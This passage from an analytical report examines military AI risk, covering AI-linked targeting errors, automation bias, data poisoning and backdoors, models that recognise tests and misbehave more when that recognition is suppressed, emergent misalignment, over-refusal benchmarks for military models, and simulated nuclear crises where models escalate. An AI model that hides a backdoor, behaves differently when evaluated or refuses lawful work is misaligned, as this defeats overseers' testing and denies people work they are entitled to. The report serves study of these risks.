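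These accounts are more compatible than they sound. People made the original error and failed to correct it, but confidence in the software may have made it less likely that anyone would notice. Even if Palantir is right that Maven did what its makers intended, staff who expected more of it would still have been relying on a check that did not exist.

Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The software may have picked out the site itself, or it may only have passed along an entry from the old list. It is not publicly known whether Claude or any other language model processed a document about the building. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

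After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the official databases, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. These changes would probably have helped at Minab, but they also give staff a better reason to assume the software will catch what they miss, and that assumption was part of the problem.

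### The false report about a Chinese ship

At Minab the false information was already in a database, but in a second case a model produced it. CNN, citing four people familiar with the episode, reported in September 2026 that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during the Iran war because of a false intelligence report.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Schuler (2026) observes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar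 format made the claim look like conventional intelligence. Readers further up the chain had little reason to suspect that the claim came from a chatbot.

Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since a boarding need not lead to shooting, but China would have treated it as a serious incident. CENTCOM did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

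The case supports both sides. People caught the error before anyone boarded the ship, so the process worked in the end. But the first person who could have caught it missed it, and the correction came very late. A boarding takes time to organise, which gave officials a chance to look again. They might not have had that chance if the same report had led to a missile strike. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

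### Experiments on automation bias

We can't tell from either case how often people accept a wrong recommendation, because nobody has published how many they rejected. An experiment can measure this directly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, tried to tell whether a military aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy.

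Participants first did five practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft that was partly or entirely obscured. In most rounds, after answering, they received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. Horowitz and Kahn also varied whether they described the AI system or analyst as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

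Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion, but they had no reason to change when the suggestion agreed with them. If right and wrong suggestions were equally common, about half would have contradicted the first answer, whatever the participant's skill. Participants would then have deferred in roughly 46% of disagreements, to advice that was right only half the time, though they had no way of knowing this. The figure combines human and AI advice. It also combines good and bad advice, so it measures willingness to defer, which is not quite the same as automation bias.

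People with a middling score on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience were the most likely to switch to follow the AI. They did so 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people at the bottom of the index and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, and that people who know more have learned when to doubt it. If this applies to soldiers, the doubling of Maven's users in 2026 is a worry, because many of the new users may know enough about AI to trust it but not enough to question it.

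Participants were less than two percentage points more likely to follow an AI system described as extensively tested than one described as still undergoing testing, while harder rounds made them 3.5 points more likely to follow the AI. Labeling a tool experimental may therefore not make officers much more careful.

The participants were members of the public answering a survey, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Horowitz and Kahn defend the choice on the grounds that fairly junior personnel do this kind of identification and that there is no reason to expect them to behave differently from the public. This is only partly convincing, because trained crews have practice, procedures and personal responsibility, which could make them more careful. They may also have spent months with a system that is usually right, which could make them less careful. Together with the annotation experiment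 described earlier, the study makes a moderate amount of automation bias in targeting seem likely, but it doesn't measure the rate in a real headquarters.

### Whether these are cases of loss of control

One can object that none of this is loss of control. At Minab the database was wrong, and the missiles went where commanders sent them. The chatbot that invented a nuclear cargo was unreliable, but it did not resist anyone, and officials stopped the operation as soon as they understood the mistake. Such disasters also have a long history. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places Minab alongside a US strike on an Afghan medical facility in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. On this view, the remedies are better data and more reviewers, and calling the problem loss of control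 distracts from them.

The objection is right that neither case counts as loss of control, since people could still correct or stop the AI system in both. If the term covered any strike that hits the wrong building, it would also cover artillery errors from long before AI. At most, Minab shows a step towards passive loss of control, in which human supervision becomes a formality.

These cases are still evidence about what would happen if a model went wrong more seriously. To the officers who approve a target, a recommendation looks much the same whether the fault behind it is an old database entry, an invented fact or a misaligned objective. If they miss an innocent mistake that an internet search would have exposed, they are unlikely to catch a model that produces plausible reasons for a bad target. The Chinese ship case is better evidence for this than Minab, because the false claim came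 from a model and passed through an analyst and an official report before anyone stopped it. Minab mainly shows that the later checks were weak, and they might have been just as weak without Maven.

AI also increases the number of mistakes that one fault can cause. An analyst who misreads a photograph affects one target, or a few. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that design flaws can easily have outsized effects when software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. A flaw in 1% of Maven's output would have affected about 130 of the 13,000 targets.

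The reply is also limited because it addresses only m, the chance that people miss a failure, and not p, the chance that a model fails. Weak checks in a headquarters would matter much less if serious misalignment turned out to be very rare. Still, armed forces could measure m without waiting for another disaster. They could plant known errors in the target lists they use for exercises and compare how many the reviewers catch with 42 minutes per target and with three.

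## How war makes loss of control more likely

In *Off Target*, CNAS argues that misalignment may be more likely in national security work than elsewhere. War creates situations that nobody trained the system for, and the enemy tries to create more of them. Armed forces also need models to keep secrets, deceive and help use force, which developers mostly train them not to do.

CNAS acknowledges that little research has examined whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave. Most of its evidence comes from non-military laboratory experiments, so its argument depends on how well those results apply to military settings.

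### Unfamiliar conditions

Misalignment can stay hidden as long as the intended objective and the wrong one lead to the same behaviour. For the coin-seeking agent described earlier, going right led to the coin until researchers moved it. The agent still crossed the level competently, so a tester measuring only its skill would have seen nothing wrong. CNAS suggests that a military system might similarly learn to win battles without regard for the risk of escalation. The flaw might never show in exercises, where no real enemy can escalate.

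A change of conditions can expose a flaw that testing missed. Suppose a system misbehaves only in a situation that comes up once in 1,000 cases in peacetime. A test of 500 peacetime cases has a 61% chance of missing the problem. If the same situation comes up once in 20 cases during a war, a headquarters that handles 100 cases a day will have about five failures a day, even though the software hasn't changed. The staff may not realise that anything is different. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes how operators can go on assuming that training conditions still apply, while their safety procedures no longer fit what the system does.

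The coin problem was fairly easy to fix. The original experiment, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), showed that the failure became rarer as the training levels became more varied. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. But the researchers knew which feature to vary, while an army preparing for its next war has to guess which features will matter, and its enemy will try to make it guess wrong.

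A model may also behave differently in real use than in testing. CNAS reports that on some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising a possible test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often. Such a model could pass a military trial and do worse in the field. The same could happen after a bank's trial, so this is a reason to distrust tests in general, not evidence that military use is riskier.

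*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to wartime conditions. It gave nine language models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a course of action. Three language models scored the answers from 0 to 1 on choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. The study then repeated the test with sentences deleted from each scenario. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with full information, 0.82 with 20% missing, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. When more than 40% was missing, the models tended to rely on whatever simple facts remained, such as troop numbers, rather than become more cautious or ask for clarification.

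The three models that scored the test were also among the nine that took it, and the experiment included no human officers for comparison, who would presumably also do worse with missing information. The bad decisions it measured are evidence of unreliability, as is Maven's loss of accuracy in bad weather, the clearest evidence from a fielded military system. Both results make it quite likely that AI systems fail more often in the confusion of war, but neither shows that war reveals hidden misalignment.

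### Jamming, deception and poisoned data

Unlike bad weather, an enemy looks for a system's weak points. In the invented example, an enemy who discovered the one-in-1,000 situation could create it every day. A failure rate measured in peacetime may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in war.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 lists jamming, decoys, cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) among the possible causes of failure (Human Rights Watch, 2023). False information may be harder for language models to handle than missing information. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the details in their scenarios with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.48, compared with 0.74 when the same share was missing. The models tended to choose one report arbitrarily and ignore the contradiction.

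An enemy can also interfere long before a war through data poisoning, which means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. The result may be a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, so ordinary tests are likely to miss it.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the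 training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Developers take much of their training data from the public web, where a hostile state can publish as easily as anyone else. But Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, which is very different from misidentifying targets, and today's frontier models are far larger than the 13 billion parameters of their largest model. In a related experiment, they also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. However, CNAS cites an Anthropic experiment in which models with backdoors passed standard safety tests and kept the harmful behaviour through later safety training.

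Poisoning is as much a civilian problem as a military one, because it happens before anyone deploys the model. But war changes the motive for using a backdoor. A state that had planted one would have good reason to wait for a conflict before using it.

### Lost communications

Operators can't recall a weapon if an enemy has cut their communications link to it. An enemy can therefore turn an ordinary mistake into a loss of control, at least for a short time, without affecting the weapon's software.

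Designers can prepare for this by deciding in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires a weapon that can't finish an attack within the intended time and area to break off the attack or request further input from an operator. If the enemy is jamming the link, the weapon can only break off. The 2012 version already required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not choose new targets after losing contact.

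These rules create a military disadvantage. If weapons abort their attacks when jammed, an enemy can defeat them by jamming them, so armed forces have a reason to let weapons continue without human contact. Many Ukrainian drones can already guide themselves over the last several hundred metres to a target if jamming breaks the link. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so very little control is lost if a person has already chosen the target. The loss of control would be much more serious if a weapon spent two hours out of contact while searching for its own targets.

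A unit that loses its connection to distant data centres also has to rely on whatever AI it carries, which usually means a smaller model. Li and colleagues tested three models small enough to run on a laptop. Where the law of war imposed a limit, these models' recommendations respected it only 31% to 38.5% of the time, compared with 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. Heavy compression, which saves memory, reduced the small models' rates to between 7.5% and 14.5%. These results matter mainly for staff at a cut-off headquarters who still want planning advice, since a drone doesn't need a language model to steer towards a tank.

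Stopping an AI system may be difficult even when communications work. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that in civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not between great powers, people might recognise that a system had gone wrong, but nobody might have the undisputed authority and safe access needed to shut it down. They also note that satellite images and other open sources could make failures in war zones easier to spot. They consider the link between these conflicts and loss of control too speculative for even rough estimates.

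### Authorised deception and force

Developers have often tried to make models helpful, honest and harmless. But an intelligence agency needs a model that withholds information from users without clearance, and a military headquarters may need one that helps to mislead the enemy or plan an attack. The same action can be right or wrong depending on who authorised it, which CNAS considers much harder to teach. If the training fails, the model may refuse lawful work, or it may deceive and break rules without authorisation.

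Refusals are easier to measure. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 questions by US Army veterans, who deliberately wrote questions that a model might treat as unsafe. The public models refused between 26% (DeepSeek R1) and 98% (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite) of the questions, and one of the military models refused 97%. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models.

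In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. They found very few refusals, but they had screened the questions to avoid violence. The rate in everyday military work probably lies somewhere between these two results. The refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to concern serious matters, such as when troops may open fire, and words like "engage" seem to have triggered some of them.

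Models also seem to refuse based on the topic more than on any judgment about what is lawful. In Li and colleagues' tests, the closed commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet region.

An outright refusal is usually a fairly safe failure, because the operator can see it and do the job another way. A vague or evasive answer is easier to overlook. One model in FitzGerald and colleagues' study gave such answers to 21% of the questions.

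The opposite failure is more worrying. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this happened when researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice or insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears in many kinds and sizes of model, but its cause is still disputed. If training a military model to deceive an enemy had the same effect, it might begin to deceive its own officers.

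This is a large inference. The models in these experiments learned from bad advice and bad code, which is quite different from lawful deception under orders, and training on good advice did not have the same effect. CNAS also cites an Anthropic result in which researchers presented exploiting loopholes as acceptable during training, and models still exploited them but did not go on to misbehave more generally. Training that presents deception as legitimate only in certain circumstances might likewise avoid causing broader misbehavior. Misalignment may also be reversible. In one case in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it completely.

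CNAS also suggests that stories about military AI turning on its operators, which are common in training data, could influence models in military use. This is the weakest part of its argument, and developers could filter out many of these stories if they proved harmful.

### Existing protections and civilian attacks

Armed forces were designing equipment for hostile conditions long before AI. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons against "adaptive adversaries". The most sensitive weapons also need a new senior review if the expected countermeasures or operating environment change substantially. The coin experiment suggests much the same remedy, and few civilian products have to meet such a standard.

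But the directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and decision support, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that drafts intelligence reports. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes a suitable test for military AI agents. Operators would write ordinary instructions, such as an order to abort a mission, and a separate team would surround those instructions with false intelligence reports and spoofed sensor data. The agent would pass if it still interpreted each instruction as the operator meant it.

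Isolated networks offer another protection. A model on a classified network with no outside connection can't copy itself to a server elsewhere, which makes a permanent loss of control less likely. Isolation does less to prevent harm inside the network. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) likens a misaligned model in a government agency to an untrustworthy employee, who is dangerous because of the access the agency has already granted. Isolation also doesn't remove a backdoor that entered the model during training.

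Some military work can't be isolated. A model that carries out cyberattacks, for example, is most useful with direct internet access. CNAS expects national security agencies to be among the first users of the most capable hacking models, and so perhaps the first to face a model that can copy itself out of their control.

Criminals and hostile states constantly attack civilian systems even in peacetime, which is a good reason to doubt that hostile interference is a specifically military problem. But a criminal often needs a bank's systems to keep working well enough to steal from, whereas an enemy army benefits when the systems fail. Constant attacks also give civilian defenders regular practice, while an army at peace may not find out how its AI copes with a determined enemy until a war begins. However, Kempkey and colleagues say that war could make commanders more cautious about unpredictable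 systems, since a failure might be disastrous for their own side.

Targeting systems might not top the ranking even if war made them fail much more often. With the invented numbers used earlier, the yearly chance of losing control of them would have to rise from 20% to more than 83% before their expected loss exceeded that of the laboratories. Nuclear warning systems would exceed it if their yearly chance rose from 1% to 1.7%.

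## Nuclear forces and the worst possible outcome

Nuclear war is the strongest reason to rank the military first by worst-case harm. No other military failure could kill as many people. Among the outcomes researchers discuss for AI in any setting, only human extinction or near-extinction would be worse.

### How many people a nuclear war could kill

Published estimates of deaths from nuclear war range from tens of millions to more than five billion, mostly because they cover different wars and causes of death. *Plan A* (2019), a simulation by Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, estimated that a war between Russia and NATO would kill about 34 million people and injure about 57 million in the first few hours, not counting the effects of fallout and hunger.

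Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) also estimated deaths from famine. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. They estimate that if India and Pakistan used 100 weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, 27 million people would die directly and about 255 million would starve within two years. For a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, they estimate 360 million direct deaths and more than five billion from starvation. These famine estimates assume that international food trade stops. Scientists also disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to cause severe cooling. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little would.

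The invented figures in the earlier table include an average of 10 million deaths for each nuclear warning failure that people miss, equivalent to a 1-in-500 chance of a war that kills five billion. If the average were 27 million, the expected annual loss from nuclear warning would rise from $3 billion to $8.1 billion, above that of the laboratories.

Nuclear war was possible long before AI, so only the risk that AI adds should count. Suppose AI raised the yearly risk of a mistaken launch by a tenth, from Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of 0.9% to 0.99%, and every such launch led to a war with 360 million direct deaths. AI would then cause about 320,000 deaths a year on average. If AI instead made warning systems more reliable and lowered the risk by a tenth, it would prevent as many deaths. Nobody has good evidence yet on whether AI raises or lowers the risk.

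### The parts of nuclear command and control

The US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system consists of more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems by some estimates (Institute for Security and Technology, *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems*, 2025). Together they must satisfy what specialists call the always/never rule (Hays, *On the Precipice*, 2026). The weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off without that order. Automation could easily help with one half of the rule and harm the other, for instance by transmitting a launch order faster while leaving less time to notice that it is a mistake.

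AI could be used in almost every part of the system. It could detect missile launches in satellite and radar data and route messages around damaged communications links. Intelligence staff could use it to summarise reports on what a rival's forces are doing, and planners could use it to update strike options as targets move. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that the United States will use AI first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools.

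It is unclear how far nuclear states have gone in using AI in nuclear command. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Six months later John Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, wrote for the Arms Control Association that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Cotton may have meant tools that support those systems from outside, a use Shanahan considers all but certain. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and a far larger number of ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could.

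### False warnings

Warning systems have malfunctioned several times without AI. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training program that simulated one had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes.

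On 3 June 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip made American displays show first a couple of incoming missiles and then hundreds. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors again detected no attack, and the displays at different command posts did not match.

In September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. Ground radar could not yet confirm or rule out a launch, so he relied largely on his own judgement. He doubted the alarm partly because he thought a first strike would involve many more missiles.

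A modern AI system might well tell a cloud from a rocket. But developers would have to train it mainly on simulated attacks, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out, and an enemy might find ways to fool it. AI could also remove the check that worked in 1979 and 1980, when officers could compare the screens with separate sensors. If software merged all the sensor data into a single assessment, officers might have nothing independent to compare it with.

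Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose it makes one assessment an hour and wrongly reports an attack once in 10,000 assessments. It would raise a false alarm about every 14 months. If the chance of a real attack were 1 in 1,000 a year, there would be almost 900 false alarms for each real attack. An officer would be right to doubt any alarm in peacetime but would find the same alarm much harder to dismiss during a crisis.

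Petrov's successors might also trust the machine more than he did. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public and finds the military group less prone to automation bias. This suggests that Horowitz and Kahn's survey of the public overstates the problem for trained officers, but the comparison doesn't show how an officer with minutes to decide would react to a warning of nuclear attack.

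### Less time to decide

Some nuclear postures allow launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window for this decision at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled navigation to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut it to less than ten minutes because warning systems would detect them later. If staff need eight minutes to compare satellite and radar data, shortening the window from 20 minutes to nine would cut the president's time to think from 12 minutes to one.

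AI could restore some of this time by speeding up the analysis. Leaders feel less pressure to act within the window if they expect their weapons to survive an attack. Submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find, so a country that has them can wait. AI that combined data from drones, satellites and underwater sensors might make them easier to find. That would put pressure on leaders to launch early, even if nobody had added AI to the nuclear system itself.

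*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats a state's confidence that its weapons would survive an attack as the main factor in how it will use AI. A state with that confidence has little reason to automate warning or launch. The temptation to automate them would be strongest for a state with a small arsenal and a much stronger enemy.

### Escalation from a conventional war

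A war could also turn nuclear without a false alarm. Nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. The same group of hardened US satellites carries communications for both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). An enemy that attacked those satellites to disrupt conventional operations would also weaken American nuclear communications, and the US might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. An AI planning system that had learned to win battles without regard for escalation, like the one CNAS imagines, could recommend such an attack.

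Conventional and nuclear command are also becoming more closely linked. The Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy aims to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services, with AI helping to interpret the data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring in nuclear command. This could give leaders a fuller picture in a crisis, but it could also pass an error in conventional intelligence, such as the false report about the Chinese ship, to the people who advise on nuclear use.

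Speed adds to the danger. If AI lets an enemy destroy a country's conventional forces within days, its leaders may fear losing before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They might respond by adopting launch on warning, or by giving field commanders advance authority to launch. Either policy would be a human decision and would make a mistaken launch more likely.

### Simulated crises

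Several experiments have tested what language models do when they run a country in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model each govern a fictional country for 14 simulated days. The copies chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three starting situations, with ten runs of each combination.

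GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. The rate was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a strike by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." All five models are long outdated, but the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that this training made a large difference.

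In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models in a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some nuclear actions escalated further by accident, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

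Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning smaller weapons used on the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice pushed GPT-5.2 there from a lower level, although some of Payne's footnotes describe the two GPT-5.2 cases as choices. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference.

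The game's rules help to explain the 95% figure that made headlines. Territory went to whichever side took the more escalatory action, and a side with enough territory won. A model that escalates in such a game may be playing it well, which isn't misalignment. The figure also seems to count every action above a certain level, and some of the higher levels are threats of nuclear war rather than strikes.

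Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

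Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Their results differ partly because one measured nuclear use per game and the other per decision. A model that used nuclear weapons on 2% of its turns would do so at least once in about 27% of games of the average length in Payne's tournament. GPT-5.2 did so in 64% of games, so the format of the contest probably mattered too.

The more worrying result in Jensen and colleagues' study is how inconsistent the models were. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell that the model might have given a very different answer.

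Cautious instructions can make models less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked the model to think about de-escalation before acting lowered the average escalation score over ten runs by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Nuclear actions fell from 0.08 per country per run to zero. Making the model's answers less random lowered the score by up to 48%. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Panter argues that these results should reduce alarm about the earlier ones, and that purpose-built systems could do much better.

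This result is useful but limited. Elbaum and Panter tested one small model and didn't measure whether the countries still achieved their aims, so the cautious model may have given up things a government would want to defend. Changes in wording can also make a model more aggressive. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was an option, DeepSeek chose nuclear threats or strikes 8.3 percentage points more often.

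Simulations can show that a model's advice changes with a deadline, a few words or chance, but not how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. The models in these experiments acted for governments with no officials to question them, whereas real leaders would have advisers, rivals at home and their own fears. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players for comparison. Payne cites an earlier study that did, by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

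### Launch authority and what leaders believe

AI Frontiers objects that such experiments study a situation that will not arise, because political leaders trust their own judgement and would never hand over the most important decision of their lives. Autocrats are even less willing to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, holds the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

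Armed forces also have little practical need for AI in nuclear strikes. AI helps them most in conventional war, where they have to find moving targets, hit them and check the result thousands of times. Nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. An AI system would also have no record of past nuclear wars to learn from.

This is a convincing case against AI launch authority in the United States and China, but it is weaker for a state that fears an enemy could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called the "dead hand", for that situation. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the general staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send the order to fire. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI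 Race* (2026) cites it as a precedent and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

AI can also influence a nuclear decision without any authority to launch. Suppose a language model summarises intelligence during a crisis and wrongly reports that a rival is fuelling its missiles. An analyst includes the claim in an assessment, a general uses the assessment to draw up options, and the president chooses among them. Humans make every decision, but they base them on a claim the model made up. Shanahan worries most about this kind of influence, partly because leaders may not know that AI was involved.

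AI Frontiers largely accepts this point. It expects AI to make humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, misperception and faster weapons. It differs from Shanahan mainly on priorities. AI Frontiers would prioritize hypersonic weapons in arms control, whereas Shanahan wants governments to trace how AI affects every system that feeds into nuclear decisions. Shanahan's concern is closer to loss of control, specifically its passive form, because a president who can't tell which beliefs came from a machine can't correct them.

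### Human-control commitments

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The statement isn't binding and has no means of verification. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised human control in some form, as Jensen and colleagues note.

US law contains a similar principle. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use requires positive human action. This wording is softer than a ban. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, for both informing and executing the president's decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and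 Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

The US promise is broader than the joint statement with China because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the decision. But it doesn't specify how much a human has to do. An analyst who glances at a machine's summary and forwards it is arguably in the loop. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) points out that the nuclear-armed states have not agreed on what human control means. They are also not negotiating rules to put the principle into practice. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

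A binding treaty is unlikely because states could not easily check compliance. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) expects verification to remain daunting even with highly intrusive measures. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to find out whether a language model drafted part of an intelligence report. Even non-binding texts have met resistance. An early draft of the US-led political declaration on military AI called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

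Governments can still act within their own systems. Shanahan proposes that US leaders require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. Under a similar rule for ordinary intelligence, everyone who read the report in the Chinese ship case would have learned that a chatbot had helped to write it.

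## Whether armed forces are cautious adopters of AI

People who doubt that the military is the riskiest setting for AI often argue that armed forces adopt technology slowly and test it thoroughly. In the earlier formula, slow adoption would mean fewer deployments (a small N), and thorough testing would make each one less likely to fail (a small p). These claims are separate, since a weapon can spend ten years waiting for funding and approval and still be badly tested when it arrives. An army may also be careful with one kind of AI and hasty with another.

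### From requirement to battlefield

In the United States, a new weapon passes through many offices before a soldier can use it. For a drone meant to find and attack enemy radars without a pilot, officers first write a requirement that sets out what the drone must do, where, and against what kind of enemy. Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch later, because testers mostly check whether a system meets the requirement. Procurement officials then choose a manufacturer and negotiate a contract.

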